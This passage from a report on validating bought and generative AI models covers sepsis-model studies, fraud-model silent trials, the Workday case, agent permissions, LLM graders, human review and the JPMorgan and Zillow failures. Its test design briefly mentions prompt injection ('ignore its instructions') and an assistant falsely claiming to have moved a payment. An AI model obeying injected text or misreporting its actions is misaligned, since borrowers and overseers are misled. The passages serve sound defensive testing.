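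Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63.

At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 cases, so its sensitivity (the share of true cases it caught) was 33%. Doctors had given timely antibiotics to most of the patients with sepsis it flagged, and only 183 were treated late.

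Epic replied that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up, without the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that their threshold suited a team willing to check many patients. The point about the threshold is fair in that a higher one would have produced fewer alerts. But the model would then have missed more cases, and its AUC would still have been 0.63.

One likely cause of the poor result was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the score partly reflected the doctor's own suspicion. In 2024 Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, measured the effect. The AUC was 0.62 for all scores before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they excluded scores that came after doctors had recognised the illness. Other hospitals had better results. *Patient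 Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first version.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses decision trees, and hospitals can fit it to their own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had fitted it locally:

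| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which it catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version was better than the first at every site, and its AUCs were close to or above Epic's figures. The differences between hospitals matter just as much to a buyer. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases.

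Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time (last row of the table). At Michigan, the remaining cases were about 70% of the total, so catching 60% of them means catching about 42% of all cases (0.6 × 0.7). The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first, without the supplier's improvements.

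### Testing a model from the outside

Suppose the example lender wants to buy a model that detects fraudulent loan applications. The supplier says the model flags 2% of applications and catches 70% of the fraud.

The validator first asks whose applications the supplier used to get those figures, which years they came from, what the supplier counted as fraud and which cases it left out. The validator should also ask what the supplier counted as one prediction, because different ways of counting can give different but correct figures, and a salesperson will probably quote the highest. At Emory, the sepsis model's AUC was 0.90 when Wong and colleagues judged each hospital stay once, but 0.76 when they judged every score during the stay separately.

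The lender could then send the supplier some past applications to score. This is quick, but the supplier's database may by now contain reports of the frauds the model is supposed to predict. The lender couldn't detect this leakage from outside.

A *silent trial* avoids this problem. The model scores live applications, but the lender stores the scores without showing them to staff. Every score therefore exists before anyone knows the outcome, and the scores can't influence what staff do. Suppose the trial lasts three months and covers 50,000 applications, of which 250 turn out to be fraudulent. At the supplier's recommended cut-off, the results are:

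| | Supplier's claim | Silent trial |
|---|---|---|
| Applications flagged | 2% | 5% (2,500) |
| Fraud caught | 70% | 48% (120 of 250) |

The 95% confidence interval for the share caught is about 42% to 54%, so bad luck doesn't explain the gap.

The model may still be worth buying. If the lender's staff can investigate only 1,000 applications in three months, the lender could raise the cut-off until the model flags that many. Suppose it then catches 85 frauds, and existing checks had already stopped 50 of them. The other 35 got loans averaging $8,000, so the model could have prevented up to $280,000 of losses. If each investigation costs $25, the lender gains as long as the supplier charges less than $255,000 for the three months. The lender should also consider the 915 honest applicants whose loans it would delay.

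A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the alerts, and undiscovered fraud counts as legitimate business in its results. A silent trial is also difficult when people already depend on an older model. The hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study could not run both sepsis models silently, because they needed alerts to care for patients. They switched the alerts to the new version and ran the old one silently, which still allowed a comparison on the same patients.

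After release, the lender has to keep checking outcomes. Staff will now investigate mainly flagged applications, so the lender should also have them investigate a few hundred randomly chosen unflagged ones to estimate how much fraud the model misses.

The lender also needs a way to notice when the supplier updates the model. It can submit the same 1,000 test applications every week and compare the scores. As in the validator's check of 1,000 scores, this could miss a change that affects fewer than about 0.3% of applications. Scores may also change because the supplier has refreshed its fraud database, so the lender has to ask whether the model or the data changed. When it learns of a new version, it should repeat the silent trial on a smaller scale before switching. General-purpose language models need the same kind of test, but it is harder to run because their answers to the same input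 can vary.

### Contract terms

The lender can do most of these tests only if the supplier cooperates, and it has most influence before it signs. It should ask for:

| Term | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| A three-month trial before the purchase is binding | A silent trial |
| Test results with dates, population, outcome definition and exclusions | Judging whether the evidence applies to the lender |
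| 60 days' notice of changes, with both versions available for 30 days | Comparing versions before switching |
| A version number with every score | Tracing a complaint to the model that caused it |
| Permission to submit altered test cases | Seeing how the score responds to each input, which a ban on reverse engineering might otherwise forbid |
| Permission to share results with other customers | Joint testing |
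| A right to leave if performance on the lender's own data falls below an agreed level | Acting on what monitoring finds |

A supplier that won't reveal its method to the lender may let an independent expert examine the model in confidence. The Federal Reserve and OCC accept validation by outside parties, but the expert's report would not cover the lender's own data or its use of the model.

A lender with five data scientists may be unable to change a large supplier's standard contract. In that case, it should still insist on version numbers and notice of changes, which take the supplier little effort to provide. If it can't get even those, it can limit the damage a bad update could do, for example by letting the score prompt an investigation but never a rejection.

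For British banks, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (2026) sets out wider expectations about suppliers. This version takes effect on 18 March 2027.

### How many hospitals check their models

The best figures on whether buyers test models come from an annual survey of American hospitals. Paige Nong and colleagues published an analysis of the 2023 answers in the journal *Health Affairs*. In a summary from Nong's university, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, McDill (2025) reports that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias.

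The share rose the following year. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal report on the same survey, give these shares of hospitals that had checked all or most of their models:

| | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals using models | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% |
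| Members of a hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Independent hospitals | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |

Almost all of the improvement came from hospitals that belong to a larger system. The gap in accuracy checks between them and independent hospitals grew from 22 to 35 percentage points in a year.

In 2024, only about 3% of hospitals said nobody had checked any of their models for accuracy, but another 15% didn't know whether anyone had. 21% didn't know whether any had been checked for bias. If the person best informed about a hospital's technology can't say whether anyone has tested its models, the hospital probably needs an inventory first.

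In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) also used the 2024 answers, but included hospitals whose models run outside the health record system. They found that 47% of hospitals using models checked accuracy and bias and monitored performance after release for most or all of their models, while 33% did none of these for most of their models.

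These figures may be too favourable. Hospitals reported on themselves, about half of those surveyed did not reply, and a quick look at one month of alerts could count as a check. Tests on data from anywhere in a hospital's health system also counted, so some hospitals may have answered "yes" because of a test on another hospital's patients.

Funding partly explains why some hospitals test their models more than others. Nong and colleagues found that better-funded hospitals that develop their own models were more likely to check for accuracy and bias. These hospitals already employ people who can do the tests. Poorer and rural hospitals are often less able to run local tests but need them more, because they more often buy finished products, which, as Nong pointed out, the makers may have designed for very different patients.

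### Whether small buyers need shared testing

Some small buyers have too few cases for a useful test, even if they can afford a statistician. Suppose a rural hospital has 1,000 stays a year, 30 of them with sepsis, and measures an AUC of 0.75. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.85. The hospital can't tell whether its model performs as well as Epic originally said or nearly as poorly as the one in Michigan. If ten such hospitals pooled their results, the interval would narrow to about 0.72 to 0.78.

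This is a good argument for a shared testing service, and hospital systems already provide something similar for their members. Member hospitals are much more likely than other hospitals to check their models, which suggests that the support helps, although they also have more money. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* calls for government and industry initiatives to close the gap in local evaluation.

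But a pooled result is an average, and the four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study needed very different thresholds. A central laboratory also can't detect that one hospital's blood counts arrive late. Small buyers can do some validation themselves. If the rural hospital's model flagged only 10 of its 30 sepsis patients, the confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 17% to 53%, which is imprecise but enough to reject a supplier's claim of 60%.

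A shared service should test the supplier's claims and compare versions, while each buyer should check its own data feed, number of alerts and cut-off. The buyers or a public body should pay for the service. If suppliers paid and could choose the laboratory, the laboratory would have the same reason to be lenient as a validator whose bonus depends on the model's launch.

### Who is liable for a bought model

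Supervisors leave responsibility with the buyer, but an American court is considering whether a supplier can be liable as well. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations, rather than the employers that used it. He alleged that Workday's screening tools had discriminated against him. Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, reports his claim that the tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him.

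In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers, who had allegedly handed it part of the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people with similar age discrimination claims to join, and more than 15,000 have done so. A further attempt to have claims dismissed failed in June 2026, according to Sellers (2026), *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

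The plaintiffs now want to represent much larger groups of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's response of 10 November. The company says that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. Judge Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

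Workday points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This doesn't show that the features made no difference, because people who join such a lawsuit are mostly people who didn't get the jobs. Finding out whether they did would require comparing rejection rates among all applicants to the two groups of employers.

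If Workday loses, employers may also be liable, since a court can hold both an agent and the business it acts for responsible. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. American regulators had already held the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to account for face recognition it had bought.

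A contract can require the supplier to repay a buyer's losses, though suppliers often cap the amount, and the buyer still has duties to the people affected. Whichever side wins in March, employers will need records of which features they had switched on, for which jobs, and whom the software scored. Without them, an employer will find it hard to defend itself or to pass a claim on to the supplier.

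## Generative models and agents

Few deployers build their own large language models, so the difficulties of testing a supplier's model apply here too. Suppose the example lender pays for access to one language model and uses it to write meeting notes, summarise applicants' documents for loan officers, and answer borrowers' questions in an online chat. The chat assistant can also move a borrower's next payment date, which makes it an agent.

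### Where the usual arrangements break down

The lender's default model does one job, gives the same score for the same inputs, and changes only when the lender releases a new version. The language model has three jobs, and a validator has to test each one separately. A wrong date that is a nuisance in the meeting notes could, in the chat, cost a borrower a late fee.

The assistant may also give different answers to the same question, some right and some wrong. If it gets a question wrong one time in ten, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the fault. Ten tests have about a 65% chance of finding it (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

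Suppliers also make changes. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record that members of this industry group, which the Bank runs with the FCA, have limited control over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, members noted that most uses of generative AI combine several components, which firms or suppliers can update independently. They recommended testing both the components and the whole system. For the lender, the system includes its written instructions to the language model, the policy documents the assistant searches, and the software that carries out the assistant's actions. Editing one paragraph about late fees could change the assistant's answers as much as replacing the model would.

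An agent's mistakes can also build on each other. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, it finishes only 82% of ten-step tasks without an error, assuming that errors are independent and nothing corrects them. The agent may also have changed a real account before anyone reads the log.

In late 2025 the Bank of England hosted three roundtables with banks and insurers. According to its summary, published in February 2026, several participants thought traditional validation would not be sustainable in its current form as these systems spread, because it relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. They considered this unworkable for increasingly complex AI and wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails. Firms have an obvious interest in lighter validation, but the argument is sound within limits. Validators already work this way when they test a supplier's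 fraud score without seeing how the model produces it.

### Recording uses, permissions and tools

If the lender's inventory listed only models, the language model would get one line, and nobody reading it would learn that one of its uses can change customers' accounts. The lender needs an entry for each use, which for the chat assistant might include:

| Field | Lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Answering borrowers' questions about their existing loans |
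| Excluded uses | Advice on new borrowing; formal complaints |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Components | Supplier's language model, version 4.1; instructions, version 12; policy documents of 1 October 2026 |
| Data it may read | The logged-in borrower's balance, payments and due dates |
| Tools | Account lookup; payment-date change; transfer to an employee |
| Actions it may take alone | Moving one payment by up to 14 days, once every six months |
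| Actions an employee must approve | Longer delays; refunds of late fees |
| Who may stop it | Customer-service manager on duty |
| Permission expires | 31 March 2027 |

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) sets out a scheme for cybersecurity teams that use AI agents. Each workflow has a row listing its level of autonomy, the person accountable for it and the date its permission expires. Without an expiry date, permissions tend to accumulate, because people rarely object to an agent having too many until it does something wrong.

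The level of autonomy should apply to each action, since one assistant can have several. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels for medical systems, here with equivalents at the lender:

| Level | What the system does | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Gives information | Explains a late fee |
| A1 | Advises on a decision | Suggests a repayment plan to an employee |
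| A2 | Prepares an action that a person must approve | Drafts a refund |
| A3 | Acts alone within set limits | Moves a payment by up to 14 days |
| A4 | Manages a case and adapts its approach | Renegotiates a loan over several months |

The biggest step is from A2 to A3, where the system no longer needs a person to approve each case. Liu and Liu stress that more autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level. Their scheme is a proposal, and nobody yet knows whether two reviewers would usually assign the same level to an action.

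The inventory should also state how the lender enforces each limit. If only the assistant's instructions restrict it to the logged-in borrower's account, a borrower could paste in a message that persuades it to fetch somebody else's balance. A lookup tool that itself refuses every other account is much safer. In the June minutes, the Bank of England calls such a control an *execution boundary* because it separates the language model's unpredictable reasoning from the ordinary software that acts. The validator can test that software thoroughly, since it applies the same rule every time.

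Each agent needs its own login too, so the access logs show which agent did what. The lender can then compare the permissions it granted with those the agent used. If the assistant hasn't drafted a refund in 90 days, it probably doesn't need permission to draft refunds.

### The gap left by SR 26-2

Opinions differ on SR 26-2's exclusion of generative and agentic AI. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the guidance as making room for responsible innovation. The article agrees that applying the old guidance rigidly to language models had slowed careful deployment, but criticises the agencies for removing a framework without replacing it. It predicts that examiners will keep asking questions about these systems.

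Stanley (2026) argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to face the risks of generative AI. Harker (2026) thought in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had some usable tools despite the lack of rules. The lack of rules lets banks with experienced validators design better tests, but it leaves other banks with no way of knowing how much testing is enough.

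British guidance covers generative models and agents. Members of the Bank of England's consortium said that firms often classify generative AI as high-risk under SS1/23, which makes it hard to keep controls proportionate to risk. At such a firm, a tool that writes meeting notes could face the same review as an agent that changes accounts. One member doubted that complexity alone should determine the rating.

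Most firms at the late-2025 roundtables saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules, and several praised SS1/23 as pragmatic. The Bank's position has since changed. In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech, Deputy Governor Breeden (2026) described how agents are changing markets and payments. Seers (2026), reporting on the speech for Reuters, wrote that the Bank had signalled a need for bespoke AI regulation after years of insisting that existing frameworks were enough.

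International advice is no firmer. In June the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026) opened a consultation on 12 "sound practices" for AI, which do not set new standards. In its briefing *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden still expects the practices to influence supervisors and advises firms to keep a central AI inventory.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

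On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use AI, *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54). Following an executive order from that autumn, the agency uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence, so the term also covers systems that do not surpass humans, such as a chatbot that drafts emails. The OCC considers the framework more relevant to generative and agentic systems than to other models.

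The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six pillars:

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | The consequences of an unsuitable output or action | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human review; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
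| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance; human review; performance monitoring; reporting |
| Resilience | How the bank contains failures and recovers | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls keep working | Testing; documentation; suppliers; internal audit |

Human review and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars.

The OCC suggests that banks may rate a use by its potential consequences, the *transfer of agency* (how far the bank lets the system act for it) and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

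The lender's rating grid would underrate the simple agent in that example. The agent would score low for inherent risk, which would pull its rating down to medium even if a mistake could do serious harm. The lender could fix this by scoring an agent's permissions as part of its inherent risk. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists other possible factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision. The lender can move a payment date back, but it can't undo the disclosure if the assistant reveals a borrower's balance to a stranger.

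Human oversight is a more doubtful factor in an agent's rating. It is a control, so it should not lower the rating, just as monthly monitoring should not lower the default model's rating.

The framework sets no expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with it, and that nothing in it is enforceable. Most of its suggestions use "may" or "could". Even so, Morrison Foerster notes that it gives banks some insight into what examiners may consider, and many banks will probably prepare answers on all sixteen components. The framework therefore reduces the uncertainty left by SR 26-2, but only for banks that the OCC supervises.

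### Defining failures and building test cases

To validate the chat assistant, the validator first has to define a failure, since two people can easily disagree about whether an answer is "good". The lender might count an answer as a serious failure if the assistant:

- gives a wrong amount, date or fee
- offers something the lender doesn't provide, such as a three-month payment holiday
- reveals another person's information
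- changes an account in a way the borrower didn't ask for
- doesn't transfer a borrower who mentions financial difficulty to an employee

The validator also sets a limit on unnecessary transfers, say 15% of conversations, because an assistant that transferred everyone to an employee would always pass this test but be useless.

The validator then draws 300 questions at random from recent chats and calls, removes personal details, and asks someone who knows the lender's policies to write down what a correct answer to each must contain. Because the sample is random, the validator can use the results to estimate how often the assistant fails in ordinary use.

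A separate set of difficult cases tests for particular weaknesses. In one, a borrower mentions losing a job while asking about due dates. In another, a borrower pastes in text that tells the assistant to ignore its instructions. In a third, a borrower asks about a fee that changed last week. The validator should report these results separately, because a 20% failure rate on questions designed to expose weaknesses doesn't mean that 20% of borrowers will get bad answers.

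The developers shouldn't see all the test questions, or they may adjust the instructions until the assistant passes those and little else. When a test involves an action, the validator has to check the account as well as the conversation, because the assistant may tell a borrower that it has moved a payment when it hasn't.

### What 300 runs without a failure show

Suppose the assistant answers all 300 random questions without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is

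(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

If an assistant has a failure rate of 1%, the chance that it gets through 300 trials without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A validator who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%, but can't say that it is zero. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.5% would pass this test 22% of the time.

If the lender has 10,000 chats a month, a 1% failure rate means 100 borrowers would get a seriously wrong answer each month. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the upper limit on the rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

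The calculation assumes 300 different questions. Asking 30 questions ten times each is a good way to find answers that vary, but it covers far fewer of the things borrowers ask. Even if all 300 runs succeeded, questions that the assistant always gets wrong could make up nearly 10% of borrowers' questions, because a sample of 30 could miss them.

Tests of this size can't show that very harmful failures are rare enough. If one disclosure of another person's finances in 10,000 chats is too many, the lender needs about 30,000 test chats without a disclosure. Alternatively, it could use a lookup tool that can't open the wrong account, which would cost far less.

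### Grading by people and by a second model

A person can read 300 answers in a day or two, but reading thousands after every change is impractical, so many teams use a second language model to grade them. The validator has to test this grader as well.

Two employees start by grading the same 200 answers without seeing each other's marks. The set includes many answers from an early version of the assistant, to make sure that it contains enough failures. If the two employees often disagree, the definition of a failure is probably unclear, and the validator should rewrite it before involving a second model. Once they have settled their differences, the validator compares their marks with the second model's:

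| | People: failure | People: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Second model: failure** | 12 | 6 |
| **Second model: acceptable** | 8 | 174 |

They agree on 186 of the 200 answers, or 93%. That sounds impressive, but a grader that approved everything would have agreed with the people on 90%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance. The people marked 10% of the answers as failures and the second model marked 9%, so chance alone would produce agreement on 82.8% (0.10 × 0.09 + 0.90 × 0.91). Kappa is then

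(0.93 − 0.828) ÷ (1 − 0.828) ≈ 0.59,

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

The second model missed 8 of the 20 failures, which is the most important result for the validator. If that model graded the 300 random questions and found no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1.7% (0.99% ÷ 0.6), rather than the 1% that would apply if it caught every failure. This limit is uncertain because 20 failures are too few to measure the grader well. The share it catches could be between about 36% and 81%, and at 36% the limit would rise to about 2.8%.

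The validator should check which failures the grading model missed. If it missed most of the borrowers in financial difficulty, people should grade all conversations with such borrowers. The grading model should preferably come from a different supplier than the model it grades, since two versions of the same model are more likely to make the same mistakes. It also needs the written correct answers, or it may approve a confident reply that states the wrong fee.

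### Testing again after each change

A new version can have a lower failure rate and still be worse if its failures are more serious. Suppose the validator puts the same 1,000 questions to both versions of the assistant. The old version fails on ten and the new one on eight, including three that both get wrong, so the new version has fixed seven failures and introduced five. Because answers vary, the validator should repeat each of the 12 questions on which the versions differ, perhaps ten times, to check that the difference is real. If it is, and the old failures were slightly wrong fees while three of the five new ones were failures to transfer borrowers in difficulty, the lender should keep the old version for now.

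The lender should do this whenever it or its supplier changes any component listed in the inventory. A small edit to one policy document, however, may need only the questions on that subject. The lender can ask the supplier to keep the version fixed between tests. Some suppliers withdraw old versions, so the lender should start testing the replacement before it has to switch.

A weekly test can detect changes that nobody announced. The lender can compare failure rates from week to week, but it can't compare the answers directly, as it would scores from a fraud model, because their wording varies even when the assistant hasn't changed. If the assistant normally fails on 1% of questions, a weekly test of 500 should produce about five failures. An alarm set to sound at 11 or more failures would sound by chance about one week in 75, and in about 88% of weeks if the failure rate had risen to 3%.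 It would usually miss a rise to 1.5%.

### Human review as a control

Organisations often rely on people to catch the failures that tests miss. A person *in the loop* reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. A person *on the loop* monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in.

Requiring staff to approve a model's actions in advance is often too slow. If the lender has 10,000 chats a month with six replies each, spending 30 seconds checking each reply would take 500 hours a month, the work of more than three full-time employees. That would remove most or all of the labour saved by using the model. Checking only the refunds would be practical.

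People also accept too many wrong outputs. Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed studies of software that advises doctors and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The inexperienced radiologists were right in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was right, but in only 20% when it was wrong. For the very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The difference reflects both the help from good suggestions and the harm from bad ones, but expertise wasn't enough protection. Similarly, the doctors who used the hospital algorithm that predicted costs corrected little of its bias.

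An employee who approves 99.8% of the assistant's refunds may be careless, or the assistant may nearly always be right. The lender can find out which by planting errors. Suppose it adds 50 wrong refunds to the queue over two months, with a block that stops them from reaching customers, and the employee rejects 30. This would suggest that the employee catches about 60% of errors, with a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 74%. The lender could also ask the employee to work out each refund before seeing the assistant's figure, which takes longer but makes it harder to agree without thinking.

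Sometimes the customer is the best reviewer of an agent's action. Before rescheduling a loan payment, the software can show the borrower the old and new dates and ask for confirmation. The borrower knows what they asked for and cares whether it is right. Asking for confirmation wouldn't work for refunds, because few customers would reject one that was too large.

Monitoring is limited instead by how much an agent can do before somebody intervenes. If the assistant changes 12 payment dates an hour and a manager notices a fault after two hours, the lender has up to 24 dates to correct. An agent that made 1,000 payments an hour could do far more damage in the same time. The lender can have ordinary software pause the assistant after 30 changes in an hour, which works even if nobody is watching.

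Regulators began to express doubts about human review openly in 2026. Breeden said that having a person in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic", and Alexander had reported similar doubts in May. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the board's June oversight proposals as shaped by what human review can achieve at scale. Having one AI system monitor another is much faster than human review, but the monitoring system needs the same testing as the lender's automatic grader, which missed 40% of failures.

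Members of the Bank's consortium also warned in February that a kill switch can itself cause harm, for example by blocking payments when it shuts down a faulty system. The lender can reduce this danger by switching off one permission at a time. If the assistant starts moving the wrong payments, the manager on duty can disable the payment-date tool and let the assistant keep answering questions. If the answers are wrong, the manager can send every chat to an employee. Borrowers will wait longer but can still reach the lender, including when they have just lost a job.

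## Company failures and which controls gave way

JPMorgan Chase, Zillow, Rite Aid and Earnest Operations all got into serious trouble with models or automated systems. Most of them had some of the usual controls on paper, so the cases help to explain how a control can exist and still fail. The quality of the evidence varies. JPMorgan's losses led to a US Senate investigation and a report by the bank. The evidence on Rite Aid and Earnest consists of detailed official allegations, which both companies dispute and settled without a trial. The evidence on Zillow comes mainly from company statements and news reports.

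### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders bought and sold credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. These trades lost about $6.2 billion in 2012, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

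The bank limited its trading risk partly through *value at risk*, or VaR, a statistical estimate of likely losses. A portfolio with a one-day VaR of $100 million at the 95% level should lose more than $100 million on only about one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the CIO's VaR rose above its limit and pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit. Senior executives temporarily raised the bank's limit to $140 million. By then the CIO was preparing a new VaR model, which it expected to give lower figures.

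The bank approved the new model at the end of January. The Senate subcommittee found that the CIO's reported VaR then fell from $132 million to $66 million. But the traders' positions grew from a net $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion at the end of March. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* (2012) reports that the bank published a VaR of $67 million for the first quarter and, once the size of the loss was clear, restated it as $129 million using the old method.

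The analyst who developed the new model reported to a trader, who had an interest in the result because a lower VaR would make it easier to stay within the limit. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes a 23 January email in which the trader told the analyst to "keep the pressure" on the people reviewing the model.

The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and somebody had to copy figures from one to the next by hand. The magazine CFO reports that the reviewers called this process "error prone", but the bank approved the model and never automated the calculation. The reviewers had expected the CIO to automate it, and nobody made sure that it did.

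One spreadsheet also contained a wrong formula that lowered the VaR, as Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) describes. The bank's task force explained that the spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when the analyst had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change of 10 by the average (105) gives 9.5%, while dividing by the sum (210) gives 4.8%. The mistake halves every movement, so the market looks half as volatile as it is. It may not account for the whole drop in VaR, because the new model differed from the old one in other ways.

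Back-testing, which compares the model's figures with actual daily results, can quickly reveal an error of this size. If daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution, losses should exceed a correct 95% VaR on about three days out of 60. If the VaR is half what it should be, they will exceed it on about 12. The task force found that the reviewers had done only limited back-testing.

Back-testing also depends on accurate daily results. The Senate subcommittee found that the traders had begun to value their positions too favourably, which hid losses, so a validator who used the traders' figures would have counted too few bad days. The bank later reduced its first-quarter results by $660 million.

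The faulty model removed one reason for the traders to cut their positions, but a correct one might not have stopped them. The CIO breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and executives had already shown that they would raise a limit. According to CFO, the task force also found that the CIO's risk committee met infrequently, that its new chief risk officer was still learning the job, and that some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office. An accurate VaR would have given them better evidence, but they also needed the authority to act on it.

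JPMorgan Chase paid about $1 billion in penalties in 2013, on top of the trading losses. In January of that year, it had agreed to consent orders from the Federal Reserve and the OCC. It told investors that many of the actions in those orders matched its own task force's recommendations. The two regulators had published their guidance on model risk nine months before the bank approved the VaR model.

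### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, started buying houses in 2018 to repair and resell them. To decide how much to offer, it had to estimate each house's resale price several months ahead.

Zillow's house-buying business, Zillow Offers, bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). In October it stopped making new purchases. Zillow blamed a labour shortage, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that the company had struggled to read the pandemic housing market and had overpaid. About two weeks after the halt, Zillow announced it would close the business and cut a quarter of its staff.

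Zillow Group (2021) reduced the recorded value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It predicted another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had not yet bought but, in many cases, had presumably already signed contracts for. The home-buying business's total loss for the quarter was higher than the $304 million some news reports gave. Inman's *Zillow to shut down iBuying program Zillow Offers* (2021) puts the loss of the division that contained the business at $422 million.

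Zillow's write-down works out at about $31,000 for each house it bought that quarter. The Inquirer reports that Zillow offered about 7,000 houses to investors for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. It had therefore overestimated their value by very roughly 8%.

#### A bad model or bad management

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "unpredictability in forecasting home prices", which he said "far exceeds what we anticipated". ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the company found prices too hard to predict about six months ahead and thought the business needed too much capital.

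This explanation has some merit. House prices had been rising unusually fast, and training data from earlier years would have contained few similar rises. The house-buying business was also probably riskier than the early results of Zillow and its rival Opendoor implied. Opendoor faced the same market and kept buying houses, which might suggest that Zillow's model was worse, but Opendoor lost $928 million in one quarter of 2022, after the market had cooled.

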